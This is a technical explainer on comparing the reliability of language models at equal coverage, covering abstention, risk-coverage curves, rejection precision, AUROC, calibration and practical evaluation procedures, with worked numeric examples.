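# Model size or abstention policy: comparing the reliability of language models at equal coverage

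## Why can two models not be compared when they answer different shares of the questions?

A language model can answer a question or decline to, for instance by replying "I don't know". Researchers call this abstention. Some models learn in training when to abstain. In other systems, the model always produces an answer and a separate program withholds the doubtful ones. Both approaches aim to hold back likely errors, which can justify answering fewer questions where a wrong answer does more harm than a missing one, as it often does in medicine or science.

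Models differ greatly in how often they abstain, which makes them hard to rank. OpenAI's article *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives results for two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of the questions, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. The older o4-mini abstained on only 1%, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. o4-mini therefore gave slightly more correct answers but almost three times as many wrong ones. These percentages don't show how much of the difference comes from what each model knows, how much from a better choice of questions to answer, and how much from simply answering fewer.

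The same difficulty applies to a broader claim about reliability. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) tested six language models on scientific claims and biomedical questions and concluded that the strategy for abstaining affects reliability more than the choice of model. If that holds generally, a small, cheap model with a good rule for withholding answers could replace a much larger one (size here means the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts). Whether it does depends first on what is being compared, and the terms for describing that comparison come from an older field, the study of classifiers that may refuse to classify.

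### Coverage, risk and the curve between them

Suppose a model must answer ten questions and gets six right and four wrong. Its full-coverage error, the error rate when it cannot abstain, is 40%. Each answer also has a confidence score, which should be higher the more likely the answer is to be right. Suppose that when we rank the answers from most to least confident, the wrong ones are fourth, seventh, ninth and tenth.

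An operator can set a threshold and withhold every answer whose score falls below it. If the threshold is just below the eighth-highest score, the system answers eight questions and gets two of them wrong. Its coverage, the share of all questions that it answers, is 80%. Its selective risk, or simply risk, is the share of those answers that are wrong, here 25%. A stricter threshold that lets six answers through gives a coverage of 60% and a risk of one in six, about 17%. Each pair of coverage and risk is an operating point, and the risk-coverage curve is the line through all the points that the threshold can reach. A stricter threshold does not always lower the risk. If only four answers get through, the risk rises back to 25%, because the wrong answer with the fourth-highest score is still included while the correct answers ranked fifth and sixth are withheld.

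A model that decides for itself when to abstain gives the operator no such threshold. It has only one point, its native operating point, so measures that average over a whole curve, such as the area under it (AURC), do not apply to it directly. On SimpleQA, the native point of gpt-5-thinking-mini is 48% coverage and 54% risk (26 of every 48 answers are wrong), and that of o4-mini is 99% coverage and 76% risk.

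The framework is much older than language models. C. K. Chow worked out the reject option in papers from 1957 and 1970. The second, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, gives an optimum rule for rejecting and relates the error rate to the rejection rate. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) analyses the subject as a trade-off between risk and coverage, and *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) extends this approach to deep networks. An alternative is to set a penalty for each error and each refusal and minimise the total, but Geifman and El-Yaniv thought such penalties too hard to specify in many applications, such as a self-driving car that has to decide when to disengage.

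### What an abstention is worth in a single score

People who rank models usually want a single number, but coverage and risk are two. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with two invented models. One answers 5% of the questions and gets 99% of those answers right. The other answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first looks far safer because it gives wrong answers to only 0.05% of all questions, compared with 8% for the second. But the second looks far more capable because it gives correct answers to 72% of all questions, compared with 4.95% for the first. Neither comparison shows which model abstains better. The second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions on which it is most confident, but finding out requires testing it at that coverage.

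The two scores disagree because each implicitly gives an abstention a different value. Let C, W and A be the shares of questions that a model answers correctly, answers wrongly and declines, so that C + W + A = 1. If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer none and an abstention v points, the model's score is C + vA. Accuracy over all questions is C, so v = 0 and an abstention earns the same as an error. Ranking models by their share of wrong answers, lowest first, is the same as ranking them by 1 − W, highest first. Since 1 − W equals C + A, v = 1 and an abstention earns the same as a correct answer. The usual compromise is to subtract the share of wrong answers from the share of correct ones. This gives C − W = 2(C + A/2) − 1, which ranks models as v = 1/2 would.

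The choice of v can decide the ranking. In the invented pair, the model that answers 80% of the questions ranks higher until v reaches about 0.89, after which the model that answers 5% does. For OpenAI's two models, the order changes at about 0.04, so almost any credit for abstaining puts gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know".

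The value v can also be read as a confidence threshold. A model whose answer has probability p of being right can expect p points from answering and v points from abstaining, so it does better to answer only when p is greater than v. Kalai and colleagues propose stating this threshold in the test instructions as a confidence target t. A correct answer then earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. With t = 0 the score is plain accuracy, with t = 0.5 it is correct minus wrong, and with t = 0.9 each mistake loses nine points. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) scales the same rule differently, so that at a threshold of 0.85 a correct answer earns 0.15 points and a mistake loses 0.85. Kalai and colleagues point out that without a stated threshold, no model is best in general except one that is always correct.

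A score that rewards abstention improves even when a model withholds answers at random. If o4-mini randomly withheld enough answers to lower its coverage from 99% to 48%, the level of gpt-5-thinking-mini, its wrong answers would fall from 75% to about 36% of all questions. Its risk would stay at about 76%, because random withholding removes right and wrong answers in proportion. As a rough comparison, gpt-5-thinking-mini is wrong on 26% of all questions at the same coverage, so its advantage cannot come only from answering less. OpenAI's figures do not show how o4-mini would do if it withheld its least confident answers instead of random ones.

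Comparing two models at matched coverage, where both answer the same share of the questions, avoids the problem. A is then the same for both, so the term vA adds the same amount to each total, and the model with more correct answers scores higher whatever an abstention is worth. *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection* (Condessa, Bioucas-Dias and Kovačević, 2015) lists this among three general cases in which two rejection rules for the same classifier can be ranked without assigning a value to rejection. In the other two, the rules let through the same number of correct answers or the same number of errors. Reporting accuracy on the answered questions alone also removes v, but it hides coverage, so the model that answers one question in twenty beats the other by 99% to 90%.

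### Threshold and ranking

The abstention policy is the rule that decides which questions get an answer. In a system with a confidence score, it has two parts, a threshold that determines how many answers get through and a signal that determines which ones. To select the answers, the signal only has to rank them well. Geifman and El-Yaniv require only coherent ranking from an ideal signal, so a score of 0.9 need not mean a 90% chance of being right.

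Two copies of one model could give the same answers and rank them in the same order by confidence, while the second reports slightly higher confidence in each. At a shared threshold of 0.8, the second copy would answer more questions, so its coverage would be higher, and probably its risk too. An evaluator who compared the copies at that threshold would mistake a difference in confidence scale for a difference in reliability. At matched coverage, the difference disappears because both copies give the same answers to the same questions.

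Comparing models at equal coverage does not remove differences in how well their confidence signals rank their answers. Geifman and El-Yaniv tested two such signals on a single network that classifies photographs from the ImageNet collection. One was the network's highest output value. The other was the variation in its output over repeated runs, each with random parts of the network switched off. At 60% coverage, the error rate was 10% with the first signal and more than 20% with the second.

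A model that has learned to abstain may have no separate score, but its behaviour can be divided in the same way, into how often it declines and which questions it declines. Comparing models at equal coverage removes differences in how often they decline, but the result still depends on both which questions they decline and how good their answers are.

### Three readings of "abstention matters more than model size"

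These distinctions split the claim into at least three separate claims. To tell them apart, we can add a second, larger model to the ten-question example. It gets seven questions right, and when its answers are ranked by its own confidence, the mistakes are fifth, eighth and tenth.

| Coverage | Risk of the small model | Risk of the larger model |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40% | 30% |
| 90% | 33% | 22% |
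| 80% | 25% | 25% |
| 60% | 17% | 17% |
| 40% | 25% | 0% |
| 30% | 0% | 0% |

Whether moving the threshold reduces risk more than swapping models depends on how far the threshold moves. Swapping the small model for the larger one at full coverage reduces risk by 10 points. Keeping the small model but cutting its coverage from 100% to 60% reduces risk by 23 points, while cutting it only to 90% reduces risk by 7. The comparison reverses even though neither model has changed. There is also no obvious place to stop, since, as El-Yaniv and Wiener observe, a classifier that rejects everything trivially reaches zero risk. If the signal used for abstention is at all useful and there is a real gap between the models, one can usually find a small move of the threshold that matters less than the swap and a large one that matters more. The result therefore means little unless it is reported with the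 coverage given up to reach it.

Abdaljalil and colleagues make this kind of comparison between a smaller model at reduced coverage and a larger one that must answer everything. In the table, the equivalent is comparing the small model at 60% coverage, where its risk is 17%, with the larger model at 100% coverage, where its risk is 30%. If the larger model also declines four questions, its risk falls to 17% too.

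On a second reading, the claim is that a better confidence signal lowers risk more than a larger model does at the same coverage. Both systems answer the same number of questions, so the threshold cannot produce the result. At 60% coverage, a perfect ranking would reduce the small model's risk from 17% to zero, while switching to the larger model with its existing signal would not reduce it at all. At 90%, the small model withholds only one answer, and that answer is already a wrong one. No other signal could do better, so only the larger model lowers the risk. Whether this reading is true depends on the coverage and the available signals, but an experiment can test it.

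On the third reading, the gap between models narrows once their coverage is equal. Abdaljalil and colleagues assert this too, in the same paragraph as the comparison above. This claim compares two models at several levels of coverage and does not compare abstention with size. In the table, the gap is 10 points at full coverage, zero at 80% and 60%, and 25 points at 40%. Ten questions are too few to represent real models, and a single confident mistake causes the 25-point gap, but the example is enough to show that lower coverage does not by itself guarantee a narrower gap. The third reading can also be true when the second is false. Two models may converge at 60% coverage even if all the available signals rank their answers about equally well, in which case a better choice of signal would not improve the results.

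## What decides a model's error rate once coverage is fixed?

In the ten-question example, the gap in error rate between the small and the larger model disappeared at 80% coverage and returned at 40%. At each coverage level in that table, a model's error rate depends only on its error rate at full coverage and how many of its wrong answers the system withholds. A formula combines these two quantities and gives the exact condition under which a small model matches a larger one.

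### The errors that remain

Suppose a model answers N questions with a full-coverage error of e, so that eN answers are wrong. At coverage c, the system withholds (1 − c)N answers. The rejection precision, d, is the share of these withheld answers that would have been wrong. Withholding therefore removes d(1 − c)N errors and leaves eN − d(1 − c)N among the cN answers that the system gives. Dividing errors by answers gives the risk:

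r(c) = (e − (1 − c)d) / c

At 60% coverage, the abstention policy in the example withheld four of the small model's answers, three of which were wrong. With e = 0.4 and d = 0.75, the formula gives 0.1/0.6, which is the 17% in the table. The formula follows from counting and holds for any model and confidence signal, as long as abstaining doesn't change the answers themselves.

The same formula is easier to interpret in another form:

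r(c) = e − ((1 − c)/c) × (d − e)

Random withholding corresponds to d = e and leaves the risk unchanged on average, so d − e is the gain over random withholding. The factor in front of it is the number of answers withheld for each answer given, which is 1/4 at 80% coverage and 2/3 at 60%. A gain of 0.3 therefore lowers the risk by 7.5 percentage points at 80% coverage and by 20 at 60%.

Abstaining can also lower accuracy. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) measured the accuracy of separate groups of examples as the confidence threshold rose. On CelebA, a set of photographs that they classified by hair colour, the least accurate group became less accurate because the classifier was wrong more often where it was more confident. They also proved that, for a broad family of symmetric distributions of confidence (counted as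 negative on wrong answers), a stricter threshold raises accuracy if the model starts at 50% or above and lowers it if the model starts below 50%. Abstaining may therefore not help a small model that fails more than half of a hard test.

### Abstention that changes the answers

Training a model to abstain also changes what it answers. Zhang and colleagues account for this with an extra term:

r(c) = r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) × G_dis

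Here r₀ is the full-coverage error and G_dis is the rejection precision, both computed from the answers the model gave before training. The same quantities are unknown for the trained model, because it gives no answer to grade when it declines a question. G_ans is the net number of answers that training corrected (wrong answers made right minus right answers made wrong), divided by the number of questions answered. If a separate program only withholds finished answers, G_ans is zero and the equation reduces to the one above.

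A comparison between a small and a large model needs no such term if both models answer every question and a separate program withholds answers. Each model then has its own e and d.

### When the gap narrows

Let e₁ and d₁ belong to the small model and e₂ and d₂ to the large one. Subtracting one risk from the other gives the gap:

r₁(c) − r₂(c) = (e₁ − e₂) − ((1 − c)/c) × [(d₁ − e₁) − (d₂ − e₂)]

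The gap between the two models' error rates is smaller at coverage c than at full coverage exactly when d₁ − e₁ is larger than d₂ − e₂, meaning that withholding answers lowers the small model's error rate more than the large model's. Withholding answers at random lowers neither error rate, so the gap stays the same.

If the two models have equal rejection precision (d₁ = d₂), abstention removes the same number of errors from each but leaves fewer answers, so the gap between their error rates grows from e₁ − e₂ to (e₁ − e₂)/c. The gap narrows only if the small model's rejection precision exceeds the large model's by more than e₁ − e₂, and it closes only if the difference reaches (e₁ − e₂)/(1 − c). If the error rates are 20 points apart at full coverage, closing the gap requires a difference in rejection precision of 50 points at 60% coverage and 100 points at 80%. At 80% coverage, the small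 model can therefore match the large model's error rate only if all of the small model's withheld answers are wrong and all of the large model's are right.

Rejection precision cannot exceed 1, so the gain cannot exceed 1 − e, which is lower for the small model. Rejection precision also cannot exceed e/(1 − c), because a system cannot withhold more errors than the model makes. The large model makes fewer errors, so it reaches this second limit first.

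Suppose a small model has an error rate of 40% and a large one 20%. These rates illustrate both ceilings and are realistic. The figures of Zhang and colleagues imply about 40% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 19% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on TriviaQA, a test of trivia questions, though these two models are of similar size. Suppose also that both confidence signals rank every correct answer above every wrong one. At 80% coverage, both systems withhold only wrong answers. The small model's risk falls to 25% and the large model's to zero, so the gap grows from 20 to 25 points. Below 80%, the large model can withhold only correct answers, while the small model still has wrong ones to withhold. The gap is back to 20 points at 75% coverage and closes at 60%.

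Real signals do not rank answers perfectly. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, use perfect ranking as an upper bound and break down the shortfall of real classifiers into several sources, including questions whose answer the input does not determine, the limits of the model, and confidence scores that put answers in the wrong order. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that the best achievable rule for a given model and coverage is to withhold the answers most likely to be wrong. Even this rule can fall far short of the bound. If every answer had the same 60% chance of being right, no rule could separate right answers from wrong ones, and d would equal e.

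### An imperfect signal, in points and as a ratio

Now suppose both models have a signal of the same moderate quality, such that a threshold that keeps a share u of a model's correct answers keeps a share u³ of its wrong ones. Keeping 90% of the correct answers then means keeping 73% of the wrong ones, and keeping half of the correct answers means keeping 12.5% of the wrong ones. With full-coverage errors of 40% and 20%, the risks are as follows.

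| Coverage | Risk of the small model | Risk of the large model | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40.0% | 20.0% | 20.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 37.2% | 17.7% | 19.5 | 2.1 |
| 80% | 34.0% | 15.2% | 18.8 | 2.2 |
| 60% | 26.5% | 10.2% | 16.3 | 2.6 |
| 40% | 17.0% | 5.3% | 11.7 | 3.2 |

The difference between the two models' error rates shrinks in percentage points as coverage falls, but the ratio between them grows. The small model is wrong twice as often as the large one at full coverage and more than three times as often at 40% coverage. Two studies with identical data can therefore reach opposite conclusions if one reports only the difference and the other reports only the ratio.

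The ratio of the two risks falls only when d₁/e₁ is larger than d₂/e₂, which means that the system catches a larger share of the small model's errors than of the large model's. In the table, it catches 32% of the small model's errors at 80% coverage and 39% of the large model's, so the ratio rises. This condition is stricter than the one for the gap in points: as long as the small model's signal beats random withholding, a lower ratio implies a narrower gap, but the reverse does not hold. The gap in points is the number of extra errors per hundred answers that a user of the small model gets. The ratio becomes more informative when both risks are low, since a gap of two points can separate 1% from 3%.

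Improving both models' signals can also widen the gap between them at high coverage. With the u³ signal, near full coverage, the odds that a withheld answer is wrong are three times the odds for the model's answers in general. For the small model, d is then 67% against an e of 40%, a gain of 27 points. For the large model, it is 43% against 20%, a gain of 23 points, so the gap narrows. If the signal raised the odds tenfold, the gains would be 47 and 51 points, and the gap would widen at first, as it does under perfect ranking. At these error rates, the gains are equal when the factor is six.

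Assuming equal signals may also overstate the small model's reliability. Jones and colleagues tested a similar assumption on groups within one classifier. They compared each classifier with a reference that kept the same share of correct answers in every group and the same share of wrong answers in every group. The least accurate group did worse than under this reference because it contained disproportionately many confident errors. On MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, lowering average coverage to 50% cut that group's error from 35% to 25% and the next-worst group's from 23% to 5%, so the gap grew from 12 to 20 points. The groups shared a threshold and so differed in coverage, unlike in a matched comparison, but confident errors could similarly limit how much a weaker model's error falls when it abstains.

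### Measuring the ranking apart from the accuracy

Rejection precision changes with coverage, so to describe a signal with one number, researchers use the error-detection AUROC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Perfect ranking gives 1 and chance gives 0.5. AUROC stands for the area under the ROC curve, which here plots the share of correct answers kept against the share of wrong answers kept as the threshold moves. The u³ signal has an AUROC of 0.75. Real signals can be much weaker. In the tests in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026), the confidence that small language models stated in words had an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.66.

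Since the AUROC always compares one correct answer with one wrong answer, it does not depend on how many there are of each. Both models in the table have an AUROC of 0.75, yet their risks differ at every coverage. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, derived a formula that combines the AUROC with accuracy. They take the share of all questions that the system answers wrongly, c × r(c), and average it over all coverages:

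average = e²/2 + e(1 − e)(1 − AUROC)

To see why, suppose we draw two answers at random and set the threshold at the second answer's confidence. Averaging over coverages then gives the probability that the first answer is wrong but still accepted. Both answers are wrong with probability e², in which case the first ranks higher half the time. The first is wrong and the second right with probability e(1 − e), in which case the first ranks higher with probability 1 − AUROC.

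A random ranking gives an average of e/2. Subtracting the formula from this shows how much the signal saves:

saving = (AUROC − 1/2) × e(1 − e)

The factor e(1 − e) is 0.24 for the small model and 0.16 for the large one, so at equal AUROC the small model saves 50% more. If the small model's AUROC is 0.65, the large model needs 0.725 to save the same amount. Whether abstention helps the small model catch up on average depends on how much better the large model ranks its answers and on how difficult the test is. Difficulty matters because e(1 − e) is largest at an error rate of 50%. On a harder test, with error rates of 80% for the small model and 60% for the large one, the factors are 0.16 and 0.24, and the large model saves more at equal AUROC. These are averages over coverage, and the result can differ at a single coverage. With the original error rates and perfect ranking, for example,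 the large model saves more at 80% coverage.

When two models are equally accurate, comparing their rankings is enough. In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved that one such model has the better ROC curve throughout if and only if it has the better risk-coverage curve throughout. At the same coverage, the model with lower risk keeps fewer wrong answers and more correct ones. Both models have the same total number of each, so it also keeps a smaller share of its wrong answers and a larger share of its correct ones, which gives it a better point on the ROC curve. If the curves cross, a higher AUROC does not guarantee a lower risk at every coverage.

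When models differ in accuracy, the one with more errors can have a higher AUROC. Ding and colleagues took an image classifier with 95.3% accuracy on 10,000 test images and changed its 300 least confident correct answers to wrong ones. The altered version can't be better at any threshold, but its AUROC rose from 0.937 to 0.981 because the new errors all had low confidence and were easy to tell from the remaining correct answers. The area under the risk-coverage curve got 38% worse.

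A less accurate model can be safer at low coverage. *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) compares two hypothetical models. The first is right 95% of the time but equally confident in every answer, so its risk is 5% at every coverage. The second is right only 40% of the time but ranks every correct answer above every wrong one, so its risk is zero up to 40% coverage. By the formula for r(c), their risks are equal at about 42% coverage. In the paper's tests of real image classifiers, EfficientNet-V2-XL was more accurate overall than ViT-B/32-SAM and had a better AURC, but it could not exceed 95% accuracy at any coverage, while ViT-B/32-SAM did so at every coverage below 50%.

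### Why better calibration does not close the gap

A confidence score is calibrated when answers with a score of 0.8 are right 80% of the time. Small models are often overconfident, but correcting their scores does not change their error rate at matched coverage if the correction is strictly increasing, meaning that a higher score always remains higher. The same was true of the two copies of one model that differed only in their confidence scale. Shen gives the following short proof.

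Let sᵢ be the original score of answer i and g(sᵢ) its corrected score, where g is strictly increasing. A threshold τ on the original scores keeps the answers with sᵢ ≥ τ. The threshold g(τ) on the corrected scores keeps the same answers, because g(sᵢ) ≥ g(τ) exactly when sᵢ ≥ τ. Conversely, if a threshold on the corrected scores keeps at least one answer, the lowest original score among the kept answers is a threshold on the original scores that keeps the same set. Coverage and risk depend only on which answers the system keeps, so the correction does not change which pairs of coverage and risk are achievable.

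Rejection precision at each coverage also stays the same, as does the AUROC, which depends only on which of two scores is higher. Recalibrating either model, or both, therefore doesn't change the gap between them at matched coverage. Calibration still helps in choosing a threshold, because a calibrated score estimates the chance that an answer is right.

Some common corrections do not meet the condition. Isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function, can give different scores the same value, so the system can no longer separate those answers and loses some of its operating points. Temperature scaling divides a model's raw output scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. It preserves the order of answers when applied to a single confidence score, as in Shen's study, but can change the order when applied to a whole set of options. For example, a classifier might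 assign probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 to the options for one image, and 0.48, 0.26 and 0.26 for another. A temperature of one half squares these numbers and rescales them to add up to 1. The top probabilities become 0.51 and 0.63, so the second image now ranks above the first.

Researchers disagree about how much this reordering helps. Galil and colleagues found that temperature scaling consistently improved the AUROC of image classifiers trained on ImageNet. Rabanser and Papernot found that on CIFAR-100, a smaller set of images, temperature scaling improved calibration but left the shortfall from perfect ranking almost unchanged. Averaging the outputs of five separately trained networks reduced that shortfall the most, because it adds information about which answers are doubtful.

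## How are models brought to the same coverage in practice?

To compare two models at the same coverage, an evaluator needs an answer, a grade and a confidence score from each model for every test question. The evaluator can then reach any coverage by sorting each model's answers by confidence and keeping only the most confident ones. Making the answers and scores comparable is harder, because seemingly minor choices can change the result almost as much as switching models.

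### The basic procedure

1. Put the same questions to every model, with a prompt that asks for an answer and does not offer "I don't know" as an option.
2. Mark each answer right or wrong.
3. Record a confidence score for each answer.
4. Sort each model's answers from most to least confident.
5. Keep the top share c of each list. With 2,000 questions and a coverage of 80%, this means 1,600 answers per model.
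6. Compute the risk among the answers kept.
7. Repeat steps 5 and 6 at other coverages to trace the risk-coverage curve.

Each model keeps its own most confident answers, so two models answer the same number of questions, but not the same ones. At 80% coverage, they may overlap on as few as 60% of all questions. The comparison should include this difference, because choosing which questions to answer is part of abstaining well.

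Some outputs contain no usable answer, for example when the model repeats itself or doesn't follow the required format. Zhang and colleagues kept only the questions on which every method gave a valid output. An invalid answer has no meaningful confidence score. Most of the invalid answers also came from models that had not yet received the training under study, so counting them as errors would have exaggerated the benefit of that training. But if a small model fails in this way more often than a large one, excluding the failures makes the small model look more useful than it is. A report should therefore give the number of failures for each model.

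It also helps to generate the answers once and compute every confidence score on that saved set. Zhang and colleagues found slight differences between runs even though they always took the model's most probable next word, which should give the same answer each time.

### Choosing the threshold in advance

Sorting the test answers gives exactly the desired coverage, but a system in use has to decide whether to answer each question before later ones arrive. Its operator therefore has to choose a threshold on held-out questions and then keep it. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes choosing a threshold that meets a risk limit as the central calibration problem.

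With a threshold from m held-out questions and a test of n questions, the coverage on the test varies around the target c with a standard error of about

√(c(1 − c)/m + c(1 − c)/n)

If a threshold is set on 500 held-out questions to give 80% coverage, the coverage on 2,000 test questions has a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. Two models with the same target could easily end up at 78% and 82%, so a report should give the coverage each model actually reached. The deviation can be much larger if the questions in use differ from the held-out ones. If the operator sets a target for risk instead, the actual risk also differs from the target, and *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) measures the average size of that difference.

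The held-out questions must stay separate from the test questions. In *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification*, Albzour and Lam (2026) set aside 15% of each training portion to adjust the confidence scores and computed all results on other images. Sorting the test answers by confidence is adequate for comparing how well models answer and how well they rank their answers. Setting the threshold on held-out questions is better for predicting how a system will perform in use, because the results then include the error in setting the threshold.

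### Which confidence signal to use

The common signals differ in what they require from the model and how much computation they use. In the table, a token is a word or part of a word.

| Signal | How it works | Access required | Extra cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Averages the log-probabilities of the tokens in the answer | Token probabilities | None |
| P(True) | Asks the model whether its answer is true and takes the probability of "True" | Token probabilities | One short call |
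| Stated confidence | Asks the model for a number | Text only | None or one short call |
| Agreement between samples | Asks the question repeatedly and counts matching answers | Text only | Several calls, often ten |
| Semantic entropy | Groups repeated answers by meaning and measures their spread | Text only | Several calls, plus comparisons of meaning |
| Probe | Predicts from the model's internal activations whether the answer is right | Model weights and graded answers for training | Very little once trained |

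Zhang and colleagues computed semantic entropy from ten extra answers, grouping two answers together when each implied the other. A group containing a share p of the answers adds −p ln p to the entropy. Ten answers with the same meaning give an entropy of 0, and a split of eight to two gives 0.50. They treated lower entropy as higher confidence. They also used a probe, which was a logistic regression on the model's activations at the last token of its response.

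The choice of signal can matter almost as much as the choice of model. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA at 73% coverage, Zhang and colleagues measured a rejection precision of 44% with token probability and 87% with semantic entropy. The formula for r(c) then gives a risk of about 38% with the first signal and 22% with the second. This 16-point difference is most of the 21-point gap between this model and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at full coverage. Using token probability for one model and semantic entropy for the other could therefore create or hide a large gap between them.

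Differences in the available confidence signals are hard to avoid when one model is open and the other is available only through a company's interface. In *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, Sun, Sun and Geng (2026) could get token probabilities from only two of their nine models. A small open model can also supply activations for a probe, while a large commercial model may return only text. Researchers can use a signal that both models offer, which compares them under equal access, or the best signal available for each, which compares the systems an operator could build. The two comparisons can have different winners, so researchers should state which one they made.

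A comparison that uses the same signal for both models can still be unfair, because the signal may work on only one of them. In *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy rose from 92.7% at full coverage to 98.7% when it answered only the 30% of questions it was most confident about, while DeepSeek-R1's fell from 85.3% to 55.1%. The gap between them grew from 7 to 44 points, mostly because DeepSeek-R1's confidence was higher on many of its wrong answers. Another signal might have ranked its answers properly.

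The best signal also depends on the test. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) studied self-verification, in which a model checks its own answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Qwen-7B's error at 80% coverage was 27.1% with self-verification and 36.9% with average token probability. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, self-verification had a higher error (39.5%) than adding up the log-probabilities instead of averaging them (37.5%).

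Some methods help weak models more than strong ones. When Sun and colleagues combined a model's replies to ten rephrased versions of each question, the ranking improved mainly for models below about 85% accuracy and often got worse for models above 90%. Applying this method to every model could narrow the gap between small and large models partly by worsening the ranking for the most accurate ones.

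### One external scorer for all models

An evaluator can avoid unequal access by scoring every model's answers with one separate program, which needs only the text of the question and the answer. This measures how reliable each model's answers are after the same filter is applied, so it suits an operator who plans to keep one checking program and change the model. But it does not measure how well a model can recognise its own likely errors, because that requires a signal from the model itself.

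A shared scorer may rate a model with similar training too highly, because it may miss mistakes that it would make itself. If the scorer is a large model, the small model's result also depends on the large model's knowledge, and the small model's cost should include the cost of running the scorer. Even with a perfect scorer, the gap would still depend on coverage, as the earlier example of perfect ranking showed.

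### Models that decline in their own words

A model that has learned to abstain has only its native operating point, so the evaluator has to bring the other model to the same coverage. Zhang and colleagues count the questions that the trained model answers, keep the same number of the other model's most confident answers, and compare the two risks. For OpenAI's models on SimpleQA, the evaluator would rank o4-mini's answers by confidence, keep enough of the top ones to cover 48% of the questions, and compare their risk with gpt-5-thinking-mini's 54%. Without the individual answers and confidence scores, o4-mini's published operating point gives only bounds on its risk at that coverage.

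A confidence score can further lower the coverage of a model trained to abstain, but cannot raise it. Zhang and colleagues fitted a probe to the answers that one such model gave, and the resulting curve ended at the model's native coverage because there were no answers to score for the questions on which it had abstained.

A prompt that demands an answer would fill these gaps, but the forced answers may differ from those the model would have given if it had not abstained. The prompt may also change answers to questions that the model would have answered anyway. The model from before abstention training is not a reliable substitute either, because the training also changes its answers. An evaluator who forces answers can run both prompts and report how often the answer changes on questions the model answers under both. If it changes often, the curve from forced answers describes a different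 system from the one people would use.

Some systems have a native operating point without being trained to abstain. Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, fine-tuned several variants of one model on the same data. Their system gives a single answer only if the lowest probability any variant assigns to it is higher than the highest probability any variant assigns to any other answer. This rule has no adjustable threshold, and on multiple-choice tests it produced a single answer to between 73% and 91% of questions.

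### Ties, partial answers and refusals

Stated confidence often takes only a few round values, so many answers tie. Sun and colleagues found between 1 and 13 distinct levels in each of 25 combinations of model and test, with a median of 6. In the median case, 58% of answers shared one level, which makes many coverages impossible to reach with a threshold alone.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers. It states 95% confidence in 500 of them, of which 50 are wrong, and 90% confidence in another 400, of which 120 are wrong. A confidence threshold can give 50% coverage with 10% risk or 90% coverage with 19% risk, but no coverage in between. To reach 80% coverage, Zhang and colleagues' protocol keeps the first 500 answers and draws another 300 at random from the 400 given at 90% confidence. On average, 90 of those 300 are wrong, so the risk is 140/800, or 17.5%. A deployed system would also have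 to choose randomly among tied answers to operate at 80% coverage.

Asking for more digits does not solve the problem. When Sun and colleagues asked for three decimals, the scores ranked cases worse in all six combinations they tried. Rounding can also create ties. Between 65% and 94% of the confidence scores they derived from token probabilities were above 0.99, so an evaluator should store such scores at full precision.

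The scoring of partial answers affects both coverage and risk. Zhang and colleagues used a language model as the judge and gave it instructions that include a question about the names of Barack Obama's two children. The reply "Malia" counts as wrong, but a reply that names Malia and admits to being unsure about the other child counts as an abstention. Two models with the same knowledge can therefore get different coverage and risk if they phrase it differently. In *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had their judge record separately whether a reply abstains and whether it attempts an answer, so replies that do both can be identified. The system of Manchingal and colleagues returns a short list of options when it cannot settle on one, so an evaluator has to decide whether such a list counts as an answer.

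Grading errors matter most at low coverage. Zhang and colleagues' judge agreed with human graders on 91% of 300 outputs, and in 25 of the 27 disagreements it gave no credit for a correct answer. If the model was confident in those answers, they stay in the sample as apparent errors when the confidence threshold rises, which keeps the measured risk above its true level.

A model may also decline to answer because it treats a request as harmful. Lim and colleagues distinguish this safety refusal, which can occur even when the model is able to comply, from abstention for lack of a reliable answer. For example, a model might refuse a biomedical question about a toxin even though it could answer it correctly. Both reduce coverage, but a refusal does not show that the model detected a likely error, so evaluators should count refusals separately. If a model refuses even when the prompt demands an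 answer, its coverage cannot reach 100%.

### Reducing the curve to one number

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average risk over all coverages, and lower is better. If R_k is the risk among the k most confident of N answers, the usual estimator is

AURC = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N) / N

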